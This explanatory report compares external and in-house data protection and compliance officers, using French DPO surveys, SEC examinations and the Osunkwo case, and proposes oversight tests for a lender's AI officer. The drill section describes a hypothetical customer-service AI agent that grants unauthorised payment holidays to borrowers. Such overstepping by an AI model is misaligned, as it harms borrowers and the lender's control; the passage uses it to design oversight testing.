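A board that has hired an outside officer will want to know whether an employee would have done the job better. French researchers have compared external DPOs with in-house ones, and a US financial regulator has examined outsourced compliance officers. The EDPB report on the 2023 survey does not separate the two groups of DPOs.

### How French DPOs describe their work

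Afpa, France's national agency for adult vocational training, regularly surveys data protection officers (DPOs) for the employment ministry. Its *Évolution de la fonction de Délégué à la Protection des Données* (2022) uses survey responses from 1,811 DPOs, collected in September and October 2021. Of these, 1,306 were employees who served one organisation, 248 were employees who served several, and 257 were external. The study combines the two groups of employees when comparing them with external DPOs.

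| Answer | External DPOs | In-house and shared DPOs |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation listens to their advice and regularly follows it | 76% | 66% |
| They are invited when data protection comes up at the highest level | 67% | 56% |
| They have little or no doubt that they can do the job | 59% | 36% |
| Their role is clearly defined | 87% | 65% |
| They are satisfied with the role | 81% | 54% |
| They often or always find the role stressful | 19% | 30% |

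The external DPOs gave the more favourable answer every time, which is unlikely to be due to chance. If the respondents were a random sample, the true gap on whether organisations follow advice would probably be between 4 and 16 percentage points.

But these are the DPOs' own opinions, and an external DPO has a commercial reason to say that clients follow their advice. Clients who dislike the advice may also have left, in which case the DPO is describing only those who stayed.

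Working time may explain much of the gap in satisfaction. About 55 per cent of the in-house and shared DPOs spent a quarter or less of their time on the role, and only 40 per cent of these were satisfied with it. Among those who spent at least 70 per cent of their time on it, 71 per cent were satisfied. The external DPOs' satisfaction rate was 27 points higher than that of in-house and shared DPOs overall, but only 10 points higher than that of this last group. External DPOs had also trained for longer, and 24 per cent of them had taken courses of more than 20 days, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

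The survey therefore partly compares specialists with people who do the job alongside other work. That comparison is still useful to the lender, whose realistic alternative to an external officer is an employee who can spend half a day a week on compliance. It would be less useful to a bank that could afford a full-time officer.

A lack of tension is not necessarily a good sign, either, because DPOs who spend more time on the role seem to run into more disagreement. Among in-house and shared DPOs, 54 per cent of those with a quarter or less of their time for the role had never experienced tension between it and what their organisation expected, compared with 26 per cent of those with at least 70 per cent of their time for it. The figure for external DPOs was 31 per cent. As for independence, 76 per cent of external DPOs said they had never done anything in the role that they disapproved of,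 so up to a quarter may have done so.

External DPOs also report fairly often. Afpa found that 56 per cent reported to their clients monthly or quarterly. In the EDPB survey, the share with three or more reports a year was about 30 per cent. But that survey asked about reports to top management, whereas an external DPO's report to "the client" may go only to a contact in the IT department.

The gap between external and other DPOs in how often their advice is followed may have narrowed since 2021. AFCDP's *La dernière étude du ministère du Travail réalisée par l’AFPA* (2024), a press release from the French association of DPOs, covers the next edition of the survey, which 3,625 DPOs answered. The share of in-house and shared DPOs who said their organisation regularly followed their advice rose from 66 to 72 per cent. The press release gives no matching figure for external DPOs, whose share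 may also have risen.

None of these figures measures whether outsiders prevent more data breaches or unfair decisions. *What are the economic benefits of having a DPO for a company?* (2025), by France's data protection regulator, the CNIL, draws on the 2024 survey and ten interviews. One DPO reported that the share of staff who clicked on suspicious links fell from 21 to 5 per cent after training. In the survey, 42 per cent of all DPOs thought their role helped the company win tenders, as did 50 per cent of those the company regularly consulted.

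These are mostly benefits that DPOs perceive, and the study does not separate external DPOs from in-house ones. The CNIL concludes that companies that put more resources into their DPOs gain the most from them. But companies that take compliance seriously may spend more on their DPOs and also have fewer breaches for other reasons, so the spending may explain only part of the benefit.

### How often DPOs take part in AI projects

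The latest French survey is the most relevant to AI officers. CNIL's *Les DPO à l'heure de l'IA* (2026) reports answers collected in November 2025 from 2,390 DPOs, 260 of them external. Among DPOs whose organisation used AI or planned to, 58 per cent said they were always or often involved in its AI projects, and 42 per cent said rarely or never. In the private sector, 62 per cent said they were always or often involved.

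Forty per cent of data protection officers (DPOs) had difficulty getting involved early enough, and 44 per cent complained of unclear documentation. Eleven per cent did not know whether their organisation's AI systems processed personal data, which is one of the first things a DPO needs to find out.

The CNIL does not give separate figures on AI involvement for external DPOs, but it sorts all DPOs into three profiles. The best-resourced DPOs spend nearly all their time on the role, usually in a large organisation and with a budget. Only 3 per cent of external DPOs fit this profile, compared with 16 per cent of all DPOs, but 77 per cent fit the middle profile and relatively few the weakest. If external DPOs took part in AI projects as often as the average DPO with the same profile, about 56 per cent would always or often be involved, compared with 57 per cent of other DPOs.

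That estimate cannot reveal a disadvantage of being an outsider, such as missing conversations in the office. The CNIL publicised the survey to all 38,000 or so registered DPOs, but only about 6 per cent answered. The CNIL considers the sample representative and gives a margin of error of 2 per cent, but this margin does not account for the possibility that DPOs interested in AI were more likely to reply.

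### What US examiners found

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates US investment advisers, the firms that manage other people's money. Some of these firms outsource the role of chief compliance officer to a consultant or law firm. The SEC's examiners looked at nearly 20 advisers and funds that had done this, and issued a risk alert about the practice on 9 November 2015 (National Law Review's *OCIE Issues Risk Alert Regarding Advisers and Funds that Outsource Their CCOs* (2015)).

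Lawyers drew different conclusions from the alert about the 20 firms, though both could be true. Morrison & Foerster's *OCIE Cautions Advisers About Outsourcing Compliance Activities* describes the outsourced programmes as generally effective, with room for improvement in some. Orrick, another law firm, emphasised that several of the outsourced officers had not put effective programmes in place.

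The reported weaknesses are more useful than the overall verdict. RIA Compliance Consultants (2017), a consultancy for investment advisers, reports that a major weakness was outsourced officers' lack of regular, on-site contact with the firm's employees, managers and directors. The officers also struggled to assert their authority. Some firms had written policies that nobody followed, and some had given the officer tasks better suited to an internal supervisor. ThinkAdvisor's *Outsourcing Compliance Officer Role Can Be Rife With Risk* (2015) reports that officers also failed to adapt compliance practices to the client's business.

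The SEC's examinations are better evidence than a survey, because examiners looked at how the firms worked instead of relying on the officers' opinions. But the SEC examined only firms that outsourced the post, so the results do not show whether employees would have done better. In-house officers also write policies that nobody follows. The finding about on-site contact applies more to outsiders, because employees normally work on site.

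The lender can act on that finding at little cost. The contract could require the compliance officer to spend at least one of the two days each month at the lender's offices, including an hour with loan officers or recruiters while they use the systems.

### The Osunkwo case

The SEC has also penalised an outsourced officer personally. David Osunkwo was a lawyer and a principal of Strategic Consulting Advisors, a firm that provided compliance officers. In 2010 and 2011 he was chief compliance officer for two affiliated investment advisers, Aegis Capital and Circle One. The facts below come from the SEC's *Order Making Findings, and Imposing Remedial Sanctions and a Cease-and-Desist Order* (2017). Osunkwo agreed to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

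US investment advisers file an annual form that states how much money they manage. In 2011 Osunkwo prepared a joint form for the two firms using rough estimates emailed by their chief investment officer. The officer put one part of the total at "probably higher than $50m" and expressed hope that another employee had supplied a number.

Osunkwo reported on the form that the firms managed $182 million and had 1,289 client accounts. They actually managed about $63 million, and the account total was too high by at least 1,000. With the deadline close, Osunkwo named the chief investment officer, without checking with him, as the person certifying the form.

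The SEC fined Osunkwo $30,000 and suspended him from working in the industry for 12 months. It found that he had "willfully" made an untrue statement, which in US securities law means only that he knew what he was doing, not that he knew he was breaking the law. In November 2017, the SEC's *Order Instituting Public Administrative Proceedings and Imposing Temporary Suspension* also temporarily barred him from practising before the SEC as a lawyer.

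The defence had argued that a compliance officer was entitled to rely on information from the firm's managers. That is reasonable up to a point, because no outsider can check everything. But the amount of money a firm manages is a central figure on the form, and the email showed that the figure needed checking.

An AI officer could make the same mistake. Suppose the lender's officer is writing a quarterly report, and the head of lending emails to say that loan officers overrule the credit score in "about 8 per cent" of cases. The logs for 1,000 recent decisions show 22 overruled scores, or 2.2 per cent. If the officer copies the figure from the email, the board will think that loan officers overrule the score nearly four times as often as they do. The officer should take important figures directly from the logs and label any figure they could not check as the manager's estimate.

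In the *Division of Enforcement's Motion to Comission to Dismiss Claims* (2017), SEC staff asked the Commission to drop the claims against Strategic Consulting Advisors because the firm had gone out of business. A client with its own claim against the firm might have had nobody to collect from. The lender should therefore check that its provider has professional insurance, and require the cover to continue for several years after the contract ends.

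### Who answers for a failure

Under Article 83(4) of the GDPR, fines for breaking the rules on DPOs fall on the organisation bound by them. The lender also remains answerable under the AI Act, whoever advises it. Regulatory Compliance Watch's *Examinations of Advisers and Funds that Outsource their CCOs* notes that the 2015 alert reminded US advisers that they, not the outsourced officer, are ultimately responsible for the quality of their compliance programmes.

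The difference between the two systems is smaller than the Osunkwo penalty suggests. The SEC penalised him over a form he had prepared and filed himself, a job his firm's contract gave him. A DPO normally advises and leaves such filings to the organisation. If the lender asked its AI officer to notify the authority of the results of a fundamental rights assessment, the officer would be making the lender's statements for it, much as Osunkwo did. An executive should sign and send the notification after the officer has commented on it.

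Making only the organisation liable encourages it to pay for good oversight, provided it expects the authorities to notice a failure. The officer is also freer to report problems, since a report does not expose the officer to a fine. But a careless officer may lose only a client.

Personal liability gives the officer a strong reason to check the figures. For an officer who bills €150,000 a year, a 12-month suspension would cost five times as much as a €30,000 penalty. But an officer who fears a penalty may fill every report with so many reservations that the board cannot tell which ones matter. Good officers may also refuse the clients with the worst problems.

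The lender could create a similar incentive by making the officer pay for any losses, but the lender would then have less reason to invest in oversight. Suppose the officer costs €23,500 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a €500,000 loss from 10 to 4 per cent. This saves the lender €30,000 a year on average, so the officer is worth the fee. If the lender could recover half of every loss from the officer, the lower risk would save it only €15,000 a year, which is less than the fee. A less capable officer who accepted the same terms for €5,000 might then look like a better deal, even though borrowers would suffer more harm.

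A sensible compromise is to hold the officer responsible for their own false or careless statements, and the lender responsible for what it does after an honest warning. The contract's cap on the officer's liability should therefore not cover deliberately false statements.

### The ten-change test

The lender can learn more about its own officer by reviewing its recent changes in AI use than from any survey. The board takes the last ten changes, including new systems, updates and new purposes. For each one, it checks whether the officer knew about it before launch, whether the officer had given a written opinion by then, and what management did with the opinion.

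A non-executive director could run the test with help from the IT department, but the officer and managers responsible for any of the systems should not. The list of changes should come from logs, invoices and suppliers' release notes, because a list from the officer would leave out any change the officer hadn't heard of. At 45 minutes each, testing ten changes takes seven and a half hours.

The results below are invented.

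| Change | Did the officer know before launch? | Opinion before launch? | What management did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit model: new version from the supplier | Yes | Yes | Followed it and delayed the launch by two weeks |
| Credit model: higher minimum score | Yes | Yes | Rejected it and gave reasons |
| Credit model: new source of income data | Yes, three days before | No | – |
| CV-ranking tool: return to use after an update | Yes | Yes | Followed it and ran more tests first |
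| CV-ranking tool: first use for branch managers | Yes | Yes, no objection | Went ahead |
| Customer-service agent: different language model | No | No | – |
| Customer-service agent: power to grant payment holidays | Yes | Yes | Launched without answering |
| Customer-service agent: second language | Yes | Yes, no objection | Went ahead |
| Chatbot that summarises CVs | No | No | – |
| Software that transcribes meetings | Yes | No | – |

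The officer knew of eight of the ten changes and gave an opinion on six. Management acted in line with four of the opinions, rejected one with reasons and ignored one. The officer could truthfully report that the lender followed 67 per cent of the advice. But two of those four opinions raised no objection, so the advice altered the lender's plans for only two of the ten changes. The French question about whether organisations follow advice has the same weakness, because DPOs cannot count cases in which they had no chance to give an opinion.

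Some individual failures matter more than the totals. The launch of the agent's new power is the most serious, because the lender's own rule requires launches to wait until an executive has answered the officer's objection. The change of language model comes next, since it could have altered every conversation with borrowers. The board should find out whether the supplier failed to give notice or somebody at the lender failed to pass it on. The transcription software may be minor, although a short written "no objection" would have shown that the officer had considered it.

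Rejected advice counts in the lender's favour only if the lender wrote down its reasons before the launch. Many organisations could not pass this part of the test. In the national reports from the EDPB, nine of the 14 Czech ministries that took part said they did not record why they had rejected their DPO's advice, and none of the 14 always did. All 14 said they followed the advice at least most of the time. This test would count rejections, but the Czech authority noted that the survey could not show how often the ministries had rejected advice.

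#### Reading the result

No law sets a pass mark, and the pattern matters more than the score.

| Pattern | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The officer knew of three changes and gave an opinion on all three | Staff or suppliers do not tell the officer | Enforce the notice rules and renegotiate supplier contracts |
| The officer knew of nine and gave an opinion on two | Too few hours or too little expertise | Check the timesheets, then buy more hours or change officer |
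| The officer gave nine opinions and management ignored five | The officer has little influence | Have the board question the managers responsible |
| The officer gave ten opinions and never objected | An easy year, or an officer who avoids conflict | Pay another specialist to review two of the changes |

The last pattern is the hardest to judge. If the specialist finds a serious fault that the officer did not mention, a director should talk to the officer without any managers present. The director can ask what the officer left out of the report, and why.

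Ten changes are too few to show precisely how often the officer hears of changes. If they are all the changes the lender made that year, the count is exact for that year but doesn't reliably predict the next. An officer who heard of eight out of ten could, over the long run, hear of anywhere from about 44 to 97 per cent. The board should therefore repeat the test every year and look at what caused each failure.

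The lender can also apply the test to the year before it hired the officer, when an employee did the work. Suppose the employee knew of five out of ten changes and the officer knew of eight out of ten. If the 13 known changes had fallen randomly across the two years, the officer would still have known of eight or more about 17 per cent of the time. The difference is therefore only weak evidence that the officer does better, and it is weaker still if the lender introduced its change forms in the year it hired the officer.

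A regulator could get a firmer answer by running the test at many companies. With 15 companies that use outsiders and 15 that use employees, it would have 150 changes in each group. If each change were independent, a gap of more than about 10 percentage points in the share of changes the officers knew about would be hard to explain by chance. But changes at the same company tend to go right or wrong together, so the regulator would need more companies. It should also compare companies of similar size, or it would end up comparing specialists with part-timers, as the French surveys did.

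### An unannounced drill

The ten-change test covers planned work, but an officer who does well on it may still be unreachable in an emergency. A yearly surprise drill can test this. The director chooses a day when the officer is not due at the lender and tells only the people needed to set it up.

Suppose an IT employee makes a test copy of the customer-service agent with 37 conversations, none involving a real borrower, in which it has granted unauthorised payment holidays. A manager who knows about the drill emails the officer that "about five" borrowers are affected. The officer has to find the right number, so the drill also tests for the mistake in the Osunkwo case.

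| Time | What happens | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday, 16:00 | The IT employee triggers the alert | The officer should get an automatic copy but does not |
| 16:20 | The employee on call switches off the test copy | Within the 30-minute limit |
| 17:30 | The compliance team phones the officer | 90 minutes late |
| 17:45 | The officer tries to open the logs | The account has expired |
| Friday, 09:30 | The IT department restores the account | Almost 16 hours lost |
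| 11:00 | The officer reports 37 affected borrowers | Correct |

In this example the lender can stop the agent without the officer, and the officer checks the manager's figure properly. The faults are an incomplete alert list and an expired account, and the IT department can fix both in an afternoon. If the officer had accepted the manager's figure, the lender would have missed 32 borrowers, and the board would have had much more serious reason to doubt the officer.

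The drill would take about four of the 20 hours the lender sets aside for incidents each year. The contract should mention that drills may happen, so that the firm cannot treat one as extra work. The director should stay available throughout the drill to stop anyone from reporting the invented incident to a regulator or the supplier. If a real incident happens on the same day, the director should end the drill immediately.

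### Signs of an appointment in name only

Between tests, directors can look for signs that the officer exists mainly on paper:

- The officer's opinions carry dates after the launches they discuss.
- The reports would fit any company. They mention "AI risks" but no version of the credit model and no decision by a loan officer.
- The figures in the reports match the managers' emails, and the access records show that the officer has not opened the logs.
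- The officer bills the same number of hours every month, even in a month with a serious incident.
- Four out of five loan officers have never heard of the officer.
- The officer has asked for nothing all year, whether a document, a test or a meeting.
- The lender mentions the officer in letters to its regulator but hardly ever in the board's minutes.

A single warning sign may have an innocent explanation. A fixed monthly fee can produce identical invoices, and a new officer may not have met many loan officers yet. Opinions that regularly come after launch are harder to excuse, because they cannot have influenced the decision to launch.

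The officer's annual report can help the board check for these signs. The CNIL's *Modèle de rapport d'activité du délégué / de la déléguée* (2026), a template for DPOs, has spaces for the number of organisations the DPO serves and the share of working time spent on the role. It also invites the DPO to give examples of independence in practice, where possible. The lender could require at least one such example from its AI officer each year, such as a finding that a manager disputed and the officer kept in the report. If the officer cannot give one, the director should compare a few early drafts with the final reports to see whether any criticism was removed.
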